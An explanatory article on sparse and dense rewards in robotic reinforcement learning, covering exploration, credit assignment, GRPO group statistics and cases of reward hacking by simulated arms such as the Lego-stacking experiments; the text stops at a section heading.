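# Sparse and Dense Rewards in Robotic Manipulation: Exploration and Reward Hacking

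## How robots learn from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score, the reward. In robotic manipulation, the part of robotics that deals with grasping and moving objects, engineers use it for tasks whose motions they cannot easily program by hand, but they still have to define the reward. They can reward the robot only when it completes the task (a *sparse* reward) or at many steps for some measure of progress (a *dense* reward). If the reward is sparse, the robot may never come across a success to learn from, while a dense reward may lead it to learn to collect rewards for progress without finishing the task.

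### A cube, a mark and an arm

A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper might have to grasp a 5 cm cube on a table and place it on a mark 30 cm away. A low rim surrounds the mark, so the arm cannot simply push the cube onto it. Researchers train and compare algorithms on similar simulated tasks, such as Farama's *Pick And Place*, in which a seven-jointed arm moves a block to a target on the table or in the air.

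The *state* describes the situation at one moment: where the gripper, fingers and cube are, and how fast they are moving. Farama uses 25 numbers for the state and three more for the target. The *action* is the command for the next fraction of a second. Farama's arm takes 25 actions a second. Each action consists of four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to open or close the fingers. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action. During training, the policy normally includes some randomness so that the robot tries slightly different actions from the same state.

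An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. For the cube the limit is 50 steps, or two seconds at Farama's rate, and the episode ends early if the cube reaches the mark. The robot receives a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$, and the learning algorithm tries to raise the *return*, the sum of these rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

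The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. If the only reward is 1 for success and $\gamma = 0.99$, a success at step 20 gives a return of 0.82 and a success at step 40 gives 0.67, so training favors faster success.

A *value function* estimates the expected return from a given state under the current policy. Suppose the cube hangs over the mark and the policy places it five steps later, nine times in ten. The value of that state is 0.9 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.86. If the same policy succeeds in only one episode in a thousand from the start, at around step 40, the starting state has a value of about 0.0007. Many algorithms learn by comparing returns with these estimates. They make an action more probable when it leads to a higher return than estimated, and less probable when the return is lower.

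### Two rewards for the same task

The binary reward for the cube is short:

$$r^{\text{binary}}_t = 1 \text{ if the cube is within 2.5 cm of the mark, otherwise } 0.$$

The dense reward has three terms:

$$r^{\text{dense}}_t = (1 - \tanh 5a_t) + \ell_t + (1 - \tanh 5b_t).$$

$a_t$ is the distance in metres from the gripper to the cube, and $b_t$ is the distance from the cube to its resting place on the mark. The middle term, $\ell_t$, is 1 while the cube is at least 4 cm above the table and 0 otherwise. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so each distance term is 1 when the distance is zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A successful episode might run as follows.

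| Moment | Gripper to cube | Cube to mark | Dense reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 cm | 30 cm | 0.33 | 0 |
| Gripper halfway to the cube | 10 cm | 30 cm | 0.63 | 0 |
| Fingers around the cube | 0 cm | 30 cm | 1.09 | 0 |
| Cube lifted 4 cm | 0 cm | 30 cm | 2.09 | 0 |
| Cube held 4 cm above the mark | 0 cm | 4 cm | 2.80 | 0 |
| Cube on the mark | 0 cm | 0 cm | 2.00 | 1 |

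The binary column is close to what the designer wants, but it stays at 0 until the very end. The dense column changes with almost every movement, so the algorithm has different values to compare from the first episode. However, it measures something slightly different from the task. In the last two rows, the reward falls when the robot puts the cube down.

Even a binary reward only approximates what the designer wants. The one above ignores whether the robot lets go of the cube or knocks something over on the way. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, which defines the cube task in a simulation benchmark, also sets a tolerance of 2.5 cm but counts a success only if the arm has nearly stopped moving. Farama allows 5 cm. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) uses a tolerance of 0.05 units for an arm that picks up a block. For a robot hand that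 turns a block, it requires an error below 0.01 units in position and 0.1 radians in angle. A stricter test is closer to what the designer wants, and an untrained robot is less likely to pass it by accident.

Dense rewards vary more, because each designer has to decide what counts as progress. Farama's is just the negative distance between the block and the target. That distance stays the same until the robot touches the block, so a robot that has not yet found the block learns little more from it than from a binary reward. ManiSkill's version has terms like those in the cube example. It adds a point for a grasp and counts the distance to the goal only while the gripper holds the cube. On success, it sets the reward to 5, while the other terms can total at most 4.

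Many designers combine sparse and dense rewards. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) trains a gripper to retrieve objects buried in granular material. The dense part of its reward is 20 × (1/(d_t + 0.1) − 1/(d_{t−1} + 0.1)), where d_t is the gripper's distance from the object at step t, and the sparse part is 800 for a successful retrieval. Because the dense part depends on the change in distance, the gripper loses any reward it gained by approaching the object if it retreats to its earlier distance. Without discounting, the dense rewards total at most 200 in an episode, a quarter of the reward for success.

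### How training uses the reward

Learning algorithms differ in how they use old experience. An *on-policy* method learns only from experience that the current policy has just collected. The most common on-policy method in robotics is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO collects a batch of steps and makes several passes over it to improve the policy. In each round, it removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set amount, typically about 20 per cent. It then needs a new batch because, as *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (2023) explains, data from an older policy would bias the estimate of which way to change the current one.

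An *off-policy* method can learn from actions taken by earlier policies. It stores each step in a memory called the replay buffer and trains on the stored steps repeatedly, so it can still learn from a rare success long after it happened. PPO, however, would discard that success after a few training passes.

*Parallel simulation* makes up for some of that waste by running many copies of the task at once and pooling their experience. ManiSkill, for example, handles the copies as a single batch.

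Training can start from a pretrained policy instead of a network that moves at random. One kind is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *DenseReward* (2026) first trains a VLA called π0 on demonstrations of the simulated tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, then uses PPO to train it further on a binary success reward combined with a dense progress signal.

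### Exploration and credit assignment

A robot that learns from rewards must both explore and assign credit. *Exploration* means finding states that earn reward by trying actions whose results are not yet known. *Credit assignment* means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) separates the two with a standard puzzle in which an agent must pick up a key to open a door with a reward behind it. The agent must first explore until it happens to pick up the key and open the door in the same episode. The algorithm must then learn from that episode that picking up the key helped earn the reward.

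The same division applies to the cube. Until the robot has placed it once, the binary reward gives the algorithm no credit to assign, so learning stalls at the start. Suppose the robot then succeeds at step 40. The decisive action may have been closing the fingers at step 12, but the return does not distinguish that action from the 39 others. Pignatelli and colleagues note that most methods assign credit by closeness in time, so they tend to reinforce whatever the agent did just before the reward. They also cite several studies in which common algorithms, including PPO, failed to learn reliably from a few isolated successes. They considered it a fundamental open question how high the success rate must be before a given method starts to improve.

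Sparse rewards differ from *delayed* rewards, though the literature often confuses the two. A reward is delayed when actions may often change the outcome but the effect shows only later. It is sparse when, except in a few rare cases, the outcome is the same whatever the agent does. The binary cube reward is sparse for an untrained robot, since nearly every episode returns 0, but mainly delayed for a robot that succeeds half the time.

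A recent experiment shows how much the choice of reward alone can matter. In *Support2Sim*, Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed tabletop scenes from photographs and used them to train a simulated arm on four tasks: placing a banana on a box, stacking one box on another, moving a marker pen, and moving a box off an upturned bowl. For each task they ran PPO once with a sparse reward of 1, given at the last step if the task was complete, and once with a dense reward that rose through approach, alignment, grasp, lift, transport and release. Each run lasted about three million steps.

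The arm did not complete any task with either reward. With the sparse reward, it did not even learn to reach the objects. With the dense reward, it reached all four, and in the final test it lifted the banana and held it up in 119 of 128 trials. In the other three tasks it stopped before grasping. The tasks were feasible, since policies that imitated 3,000 scripted demonstrations per task, with some noise added, succeeded in 91.0 per cent of trials.

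The runs with sparse rewards failed even though a tenth of the training episodes began with the object already held above its goal. The robot needed much less exploration in those episodes, so poor credit assignment may have contributed to the failure along with poor exploration. It is unclear from four tasks and one training budget which mattered more, and longer runs might have made more progress with either sparse or dense rewards.

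### Local optima and reward hacking

The dense runs that stopped beside the object illustrate the difference between two failures that can look the same to someone watching the robot. A *local optimum* is a behaviour that no small change improves, although a very different behaviour would earn more. *Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way that does not do what the designer intended. In the experiment by Chopra and colleagues, a policy that gets no further than lining up with the object scores at most about 3.85 before penalties, while a finished placement scores 10. The policies that stopped there earned too little to be hacking the reward. They may have been in a local optimum, or they may just have needed more training.

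A robot that holds the cube 4 cm above the mark until time runs out earns 2.80 per step, the maximum under the dense formula, even though the cube never reaches the mark.

A designer can tell the failures apart by comparing the training reward that a competent placement would earn with the reward the learned policy earns. If the policy earns less, training has not found a good enough behaviour, and more exploration or longer training may help. If the policy earns more without placing the cube, the reward is badly specified, and a better optimiser will only make the robot perform the wrong behaviour more reliably.

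Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put this on a formal footing. They compare a *proxy* reward, the one used in training, with the *true* reward that expresses what the designer wants. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$, the pair is hackable when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

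"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, when all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank policies in the same order or one of them ranks all policies equally. Two rewards are hackable if a change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. Almost any dense reward a designer would write for the cube is therefore hackable in principle, but the theorem does not show how likely training is to find a policy that exploits it.

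*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a different threshold, counting a policy as hacking when it is trained on the proxy and does worse on the true reward than a base policy chosen for comparison. This definition suits further training of a pretrained model. If the model placed the cube in 60 trials out of 100 before training on the dense reward and in only 20 afterwards, the drop counts as hacking. The definition is less useful for a robot that starts from random motion, because it almost never places the cube and can hardly get worse. The broader definition, high reward without the intended result, covers both situations.

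A behaviour can be both a local optimum and a hack. Skalse and colleagues observe that some known cases of hacking are not the best available behaviour even under the proxy. Suppose the robot slides the cube along the table between its open fingers until the rim stops it, 8 cm from the mark, and stays there. Each step there earns about 1.62. If the slide took 15 steps, the remaining 35 earn about 57, ignoring discounting. A robot that places the cube within 15 steps earns at most 42, because the episode ends and the rewards stop. Under the dense reward, waiting at the rim therefore earns more than finishing. Holding the cube above the mark would earn much more than waiting, but no small change in behaviour leads there, because closing the fingers earns nothing by itself and raising the cube a centimetre takes it slightly further from its goal. If the designer added a large bonus for success,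 finishing would be better than waiting, but the robot could still stay at the rim until it discovered how to grasp.

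## Why a binary success reward gives no signal at the start

Under the binary reward, an untrained arm that never places the cube receives 0 at every step of every episode. Learning algorithms improve a policy by comparing returns, but here every return is 0, so the comparison gives them no information about which actions were better.

### The equations when every episode fails

PPO is a *policy gradient* method. It estimates how the expected return would change if the weights $\theta$ of the policy network changed slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that raises it. In the simplest version of such a method, the estimate from $N$ episodes is

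$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(G_i - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

$G_i$ is the return of episode $i$, and $b$ is a baseline, usually the average return or a prediction of it. The term after the second sum is the direction to move the weights to make action $a_{i,t}$ more probable in state $s_{i,t}$. The update therefore pushes the policy towards the actions in episodes with returns above the baseline and away from the actions in episodes with returns below it.

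If the arm makes 100 attempts and none succeeds, every $G_i$ is 0, the baseline is 0, and so the estimate is 0. An attempt in which the gripper picks up the cube and drops it just short of the mark contributes no more to the estimate than one in which the arm never goes near the table.

Some designers instead give −1 at every step until the robot succeeds, but this does not help. With $\gamma = 0.99$, every failed 50-step episode returns −39.5, and subtracting a baseline of −39.5 gives zero again. Without a baseline, each episode pushes the policy away from the actions the arm took. These pushes cancel on average but not in any finite batch, so the weights move at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) describes training under these conditions as a random walk through the space of policy weights, which may never enter a region where the policy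 earns reward.

Rare successes help only in proportion to their rarity. If $p$ is the probability of success and there is no discounting, the expected return is simply $p$, and its exact gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\;\Big|\;\text{success}\Big],$$

because failed episodes contribute nothing. Other things being equal, the gradient for an arm that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts is a thousand times smaller than for one that succeeds once in 100. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves a general version of this: as the probability of earning any reward goes to zero, so does the size of the gradient.

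*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that a gradient near zero can mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it hardly ever visits the states that matter. The paper analyses a chain of states with four actions in each and a reward only at the far end. If the policy gives the right action a probability below one quarter in every state, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. This happens even when the gradient is computed exactly, so having too few samples is only part of the problem.

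Off-policy methods run into the same problem by another route. Many of them learn an *action value* $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They train it towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action the policy would choose there. If $r$ is always 0, then $Q = 0$ everywhere satisfies the equation. If $r$ is always −1, a constant $c$ satisfies it when $c = -1 + \gamma c$, which gives $c = -1/(1-\gamma)$, or −50 for $\gamma = 0.98$. In both cases all actions end up with the same value and the policy has no reason to prefer one. A replay buffer is no remedy at this stage, because it holds only failures.

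### Groups of episodes with the same outcome

Engineers who fine-tune VLAs often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value network. GRPO runs a group of $G$ episodes from the same starting scene and compares each episode's reward with the group's mean:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j.$$

Some versions also divide by the spread of rewards in the group. The *advantage* $A_i$ takes the place of $G_i - b$ in the policy gradient. When all $G$ episodes fail, every advantage is zero, and the same happens when they all succeed. If each episode succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that a group contains both outcomes is

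$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

*Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as the average number of episodes the robot must run for each group it can learn from, $G / P_{\text{mixed}}$. For groups of eight, the formulas give the following.

| Success probability | Groups with both outcomes | Episodes per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | about 100,000 |
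| 0.01 | 7.7% | 104 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 14 |

*PATS* (2026) sets the derivative of the formula to zero and shows that the share of useful groups is highest at $p = 0.5$. When $p$ is very small, getting a useful group takes about $1/p$ attempts on average, whatever the group size, because the robot must first succeed once.

Pretrained robot policies have this problem too. Deng and colleagues trained a VLA with groups of eight episodes on four simulated two-armed tasks. On one of them, lifting a pot, ordinary GRPO had to discard 70 per cent of the earliest batches of episodes because all the outcomes in a group were the same. The share later settled at about 20 per cent. Once some groups contain both successes and failures, discarding the uniform groups and sampling new ones helps. This raised success rates by an average of 3.3 percentage points in *Interactive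 Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), but it cannot produce a success that the policy never achieves. Deng and colleagues note that both GRPO and their own method, which also scores how cleanly the robot moves, need a policy that can already do the task some of the time.

### How the probabilities of the stages multiply

To place the cube by chance, the arm has to reach it, grasp it, lift it and set it down on the mark, all in one episode. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of these four stages, each conditional on success in the earlier stages.

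| Stage | Assumed probability | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper reaches the cube | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Fingers close on it | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |
| Arm lifts it over the rim | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Cube ends up on the mark | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100,000 |

The arm can complete each stage on its own, but it very rarely completes all of them in one trial. Because the success rate is the product of the stage probabilities, partial improvement also goes almost unrewarded. If the arm learned to reach the cube twice as often, its success rate would rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000, a difference too small to detect in any practical number of trials at this point in training.

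If attempts are independent and the policy does not change, the expected number of attempts up to the first success is $1/p$, here 100,000. At 7.5 seconds an attempt, that takes about 208 hours of continuous motion, not counting the time to put the cube back. The actual number of attempts can vary widely around this average. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) gives $\ln(1/\delta)/p$ as a sufficient number of attempts to see a success, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of seeing none. For 95 per cent confidence, the arm needs about 300,000 attempts, or 624 hours.

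Running a thousand simulated arms in parallel at real-time speed would cut the average wait for a first success to about 12.5 minutes. But if the task required placing two cubes, each as hard to place as the single cube, the probability of success would fall to 1 in 10 billion. One arm would then need nearly 2,400 years on average, and a thousand arms would need about 2.4 years.

This growth makes blind search useless on long tasks. *Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search* (2025) searched for successful action sequences in simulated manipulation tasks and typically had to look about 100 decisions ahead before finding the reward. It estimates that choosing uniformly at random among $b$ options at each decision would take on the order of $b^{100}$ trials to succeed once. This is pessimistic when many sequences work, but even a large number of them would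 make little difference to a figure of this size.

### Flipping bits

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) reduced the problem to a task without robots in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. The state is a row of $n$ bits, and each action flips one of them. Each episode begins with a random starting row and a random target row. The agent receives −1 at each step until its row matches the target, and an episode lasts $n$ steps. Anyone who understands the task can solve it by flipping each wrong bit once.

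"Hindsight Experience Replay" tested a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard off-policy method that learns action values and picks the action with the highest one. The DQN solved the paper's bit-flipping task only up to 13 bits. The paper argues that standard algorithms are bound to fail above 40 bits because they will never experience any reward other than −1.

An episode passes through at most $n+1$ of the $2^n$ possible rows of bits, so an agent that has not yet learned to use the target has at most a $(n+1)/2^n$ chance of finding it. With 13 bits, that is about 1 in 585, which is often enough to learn from. With 40 bits, it is about 1 in 27 billion.

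Researchers have devised many ways to encourage wider exploration, such as adding a reward bonus for states the agent has seldom visited. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that this would not help here, because the visited states are already varied enough and there are too many to search. The bound above holds even for an agent that never visits the same row twice in an episode. Because the target changes every episode, having seen a billion other rows in earlier episodes does not improve the odds in the next one.

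Wider exploration does work on some sparse-reward problems. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* notes that algorithms which explore systematically can solve the chain of states that defeats policy gradients, using an amount of experience that grows only polynomially with the chain's length. The chain has few states, so an agent that keeps heading for unfamiliar ones soon reaches the end. In a manipulation task, the possible positions of a gripper and a cube form a huge space, but most of it is irrelevant to the task. A novelty bonus helps only if it steers the robot towards the relevant part.

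A dense reward equal to minus the number of wrong bits makes the bit-flipping task easy, because each flip immediately raises or lowers the reward. Goal relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced to learn from failed episodes without a dense reward, also makes the task easy.

### Stacking Lego bricks

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) show the effect of multiplying stages in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The policy set the speed of each of nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers. An episode lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds, and the reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

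They also trained the two halves of the task separately. In *Grasp*, both bricks began on the table and the arm had to lift one 3 cm. In *StackInHand*, the arm began with a brick in its gripper and had to stack it. They used a version of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy method that trains two networks together. The critic estimates action values, and the actor, which is the policy, is trained to output actions with higher estimated values.

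With the binary reward alone, the arm learned both halves of the task. The first successful policies appeared after about 2,000 episodes (roughly four hours of motion) for *Grasp* and 1,300 (roughly three hours) for *StackInHand*. On the full task, starting as usual with both bricks on the table, the arm made no progress with the binary reward.

Popov and colleagues attributed the difference to exploration. Random motion sometimes succeeded at each half of the task but was very unlikely to manage a grasp and a stack in one episode. They did not report the success rates, but suppose, for illustration, that random motion lifts the brick in 1 episode in 500 and stacks a brick already in the gripper in 1 in 200. Running 2,000 episodes of each task would then produce about four lifts and ten stacks. Both together would happen at most about once in 100,000 episodes, and probably less often, since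 the arm has to stack in whatever time remains after the grasp. With additional rewards for intermediate stages, the team taught the arm the full task in under 10 million steps, or about 67,000 episodes, which is too few to expect even one accidental success at the assumed rate.

### Predicting whether training will succeed

If learning depends on early successes, an engineer can count them before training. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on *minimum-time* tasks, in which the robot receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. They had the robot move at random under an untrained policy for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal. They then trained policies with soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that rewards some randomness in the actions.

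In simulation, they varied the time limit after which they moved the agent to a new starting position. The limit considerably affected how often the agent reached the goal by accident. If it was too short, the agent had no time to reach the goal, and if it was too long, the agent could stay stuck for thousands of steps. The agent learned better with limits that led to more of these accidental successes, on tasks that included swinging a ball into a cup and moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target.

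From these results, Vasan and colleagues drew the rule of thumb that ten hits in 20,000 steps are enough. At that rate, about one in eight training batches of 256 stored steps would contain a step that reached the goal. They then chose time limits that met the rule for four real robots, two arms and two small wheeled machines, and trained each from camera images, starting with an untrained network. All four learned in a reported two to three hours, although the figures for the individual robots range from 1.1 to 4.4 hours of motion.

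The real tasks had only one stage. One arm, for example, only had to bring its camera close enough to a bean bag for the bag to fill more than 12 per cent of the image. The rule amounts to one success per 2,000 steps, whereas a 150-step task with one success in 100,000 episodes has one per 15 million steps. All four robots met the rule before training, so their success does not show what would have happened if successes had been rarer than the rule requires.

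The study also gives a reason to accept a slow start. On the simulated two-jointed arm, a dense distance-based reward led to faster learning, but the final policies trained with −1 per step reached the target about three times as fast in the easier version of the task and twice as fast in the harder one.

Recent work on language models gives a similar count for GRPO. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text puzzles in which the usual tool sometimes stops working and the model has to switch to another. Before training, they calculated the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won. One run in ten learned to switch with about 10 such groups, half with 35, and nine in ten with 80. Near the threshold, runs with identical settings could have opposite results. When switching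 was too rare, training made it even rarer, because using the usual tool still earned rewards. Yet of 20 runs with four or eight times the original budget, 15 learned a switch that no run had learned before.

The figure of 35 comes from those puzzles, and nobody has shown that it holds for robots. If it did, an arm that succeeds in 1 attempt in 100 would need about 3,600 episodes, in groups of eight, for an even chance of learning. That would take 7.5 hours if each episode lasted 7.5 seconds. An arm that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would need about 3.5 million episodes, or ten months at the same pace.

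### After the first success

The first success provides some signal, but it doesn't show which actions caused the success. In a GRPO group with one success and seven failures, the successful episode has an advantage of 7/8 and each failure has −1/8. GRPO applies the same advantage to every action in an episode, so it reinforces the pointless detours in the successful attempt along with the grasp. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* that a failed episode also penalises sensible actions, such as an arm's attempt to recover after fumbling the object. A group with only one success also gives a very noisy update, because the estimate of successful behaviour rests on a single episode. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows this for language models.

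The Lego experiments suggest that much depends on how an algorithm uses its few successes. The results for the two halves of the task came from a version of DDPG that updated its networks 40 times per simulation step. With the same task and reward but the usual single update per step, the arm had made no visible progress on *StackInHand* after a million steps, and only a few of the ten training runs had learned to grasp.

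A long wait for the first success can also do lasting damage to training. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, ran DDPG thousands of times on a task where one small step to the left from the start earns the reward. Before the first reward, the critic's estimates are close to zero, and the actor follows whatever slight slope they happen to have. It soon chooses extreme actions, and in the runs that failed it always moved right at full speed. Training always succeeded when the agent found the reward within its first 50 steps, but the success rate fell to 87 per cent when it had found nothing in the first 1,600.

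The failed runs contained rewards, because random exploration still sent the agent left from time to time. The critic learned that moving left earns a reward, but its estimates stayed flat around the action the actor was taking. The actor changes only if the critic gives a slightly different action a higher value, and a slightly slower move to the right had no higher value, so the actor did not change. Matheron and colleagues then let an optimal policy collect the data after 20,000 steps, which filled the buffer with successes, but the stuck runs did not recover. Their explanation applies to DDPG and close relatives in environments without randomness, where the actor learns only from the slope of the critic at its own chosen action.

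## How dense rewards create local optima and loopholes

The simulated Lego arm learned the full stacking task only after its designers also rewarded intermediate stages, and they tried several versions of those rewards before one worked.

### The Lego reward, stage by stage

Popov and colleagues built their reward from three fixed terms and two that vary smoothly. The arm receives 0.125 while the point between its fingertips is inside a box around the first brick, 0.25 while that brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and 1.0 while it sits on the second brick. One smooth term rises from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approach the first brick. The other applies only while the arm holds the brick, and rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the brick nears its place on the second.

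The arm collects these amounts at each of the 150 steps in an episode. An arm that held the brick from the first step to the last would collect 37.5, and one that held it right at the stacking site would collect at most 75. Popov and colleagues take a mean return above 100 as a sign of reliable stacking. An arm can reach that only if it stacks the bricks within about the first 100 steps and leaves them stacked.

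They compared four versions of the reward, training ten networks with each.

| Version | Payments | What the arm learned |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1.0 for stacking | Nothing |
| Grasp | 0.25 for grasping, 1.0 for stacking | To grasp, but very slowly |
| Reach and grasp | 0.125 for reaching, 0.25 for grasping, 1.0 for stacking | To grasp much sooner, but nothing beyond that |
| Full composite | The same three, plus both smooth terms | To stack |

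Each added reward reduces how much of the task the arm has to complete by chance. With the grasp reward alone, it still has to find the brick and close its fingers on it by accident. The reach reward removes most of that search. But once the arm has lifted the brick, it receives 0.25 wherever it carries the brick, so it has no incentive to move towards the second one. The last smooth term adds that incentive.

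### Three ways the arm went wrong

While designing the payments, Popov and colleagues ran into three failures that they had not expected.

In one case, the arm learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. The grasp reward is the same for any grip that lifts the brick, including one with a finger across the underside, where the second brick has to go. To change its grip, the arm would have to put the brick down and lose 0.25 in reward per step until it lifted the brick again. It would recover that loss only if it could already stack, so small changes in behaviour do not lead from the bad grip to a good one.

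In another, the arm held the brick and refused to stack it, because the grasp payment would stop before the stacking payment began. Some arithmetic shows when refusing makes sense. Suppose $n$ steps remain and an attempt to stack takes $k$ of them. If the arm just holds the brick, it earns $0.25n$. If it tries to stack, it earns nothing for $k$ steps and then, with probability $q$, earns 1 per step for the remaining $n-k$. Trying pays only if

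$$q\,(n-k) > 0.25\,n, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{0.25\,n}{n-k}.$$

For an attempt that takes 20 steps, the required chance of success depends on the time left.

| Steps left | Reward for holding | Reward for a successful stack | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| 60 | 15 | 40 | 38% |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 7.5 | 10 | 75% |
| 26 | 6.5 | 6 | Not worth trying |

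An arm that has rarely stacked a brick has far less than a 31 per cent chance of succeeding. Training therefore makes the arm less likely to try, so it has fewer opportunities to improve.

The calculation assumes that there is no discounting, that the grasp reward stops as soon as the attempt starts, that a failed attempt brings no further reward, and that a finished stack stays up until the time limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold at 100 steps rises from 31 to 35 per cent, because the stacking reward comes later. If the arm could pick the brick up again within 20 steps of a failure and keep holding it, the threshold would fall to 15 per cent. If the grasp reward continued until the bricks were joined, the threshold would be 25 per cent regardless of the time left.

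The full composite was the version that worked, although its smooth term should strengthen the incentive to hold the brick instead of stacking it. Holding the brick at the stacking site earns up to 0.5 per step instead of 0.25, so with 100 steps left, a 20-step attempt would need a 63 per cent chance of success to earn as much as holding. A likely reason it worked is that the arm now earns an increasing reward while it carries the brick across, and gives up that reward only for the last few steps. If those take three steps, the required chance of success is 52 per cent, which an arm already hovering over the right spot is much more likely to reach.

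In the remaining failure, the arm flipped the brick over. Popov and colleagues had assumed that the brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. But the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise by turning the brick over. This was much easier than picking the brick up and stacking it. DeepMind (2020) later described the case as an example of *specification gaming*, a term close in meaning to reward hacking.

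### Rewarding distance alone

The Lego reward took several hand-tuned terms. A simpler choice is to reward the robot for bringing the object closer to its target, and Andrychowicz and colleagues tested this on three tasks with a simulated seven-jointed arm. In *pushing*, the arm had to move a box across a table with its fingers locked. In *sliding*, it had to hit a puck so that it came to rest at a target out of reach. In *pick-and-place*, it had to lift a box to a target in the air, and half of the training episodes began with the box already in its grip. The reward at each step was

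$$r = \lambda\,|g - x|^p - |g - x'|^p,$$

where $g$ is the target, $x$ and $x'$ are the object's positions before and after the step, $\lambda$ is 0 or 1, and $p$ is 1 or 2. With $\lambda = 0$, the robot pays for the remaining distance at every step. With $\lambda = 1$, it earns the reduction in distance.

None of these rewards led to success on any of the three tasks, with or without goal relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rescaling the distances, capping large ones, and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object, but these changes did not help. With a binary reward and relabelling, the same learning algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

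They suggest two explanations. One is that the distance reward differs greatly from the success criterion, which depends only on whether the object is close enough to the target at the end of the episode (within 7 cm for pushing and pick-and-place, and 20 cm for sliding). Suppose a box starts 20 cm from its target and the episode lasts 50 steps. One policy pushes it to within 8 cm in 10 steps and leaves it there. Another takes 45 steps to bring it to within 2 cm. If the reward at each step is minus the distance in metres, the first policy receives a total of about −4.6 and the second about −5.1, although only the second succeeds.

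The other explanation is that the reward penalizes mistakes, such as moving the box the wrong way, and so discourages exploration. In some of the experiments, the arm learned not to touch the box. Suppose the reward falls with the squared distance between the box and the target. If the box is a distance $D$ from the target and a clumsy arm knocks it a distance $\delta$ in a random direction, the squared distance becomes $D^2 + \delta^2$ on average. For a box 20 cm away and a 5 cm knock, it rises from 400 to 425 cm². Until the arm can aim its pushes, touching the box lowers its reward on average, whereas under the binary reward a push that misses the target has no penalty.

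The experiment is evidence against simple distance rewards, but not against dense rewards in general. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that successful work on hard manipulation tasks without demonstrations usually uses more complicated rewards, such as the Lego reward.

Distance terms can also help when the designer adds them to a binary reward instead of replacing it. Nagpal, Krishnan and Yu (2020), in *Reward Engineering for Object Pick and Place Training*, trained a similar arm with goal relabelling and a binary reward, then added penalties for the gripper's distance from the target along each axis. With the penalties, training converged after about 400 rounds instead of 650. They do not mention repeating the runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

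These failures, and others researchers have reported since, fall into four types. As with the cube, whether a failure is a local optimum or a hack depends mainly on how much reward a competent robot would have earned.

### Stages that pay too well to leave

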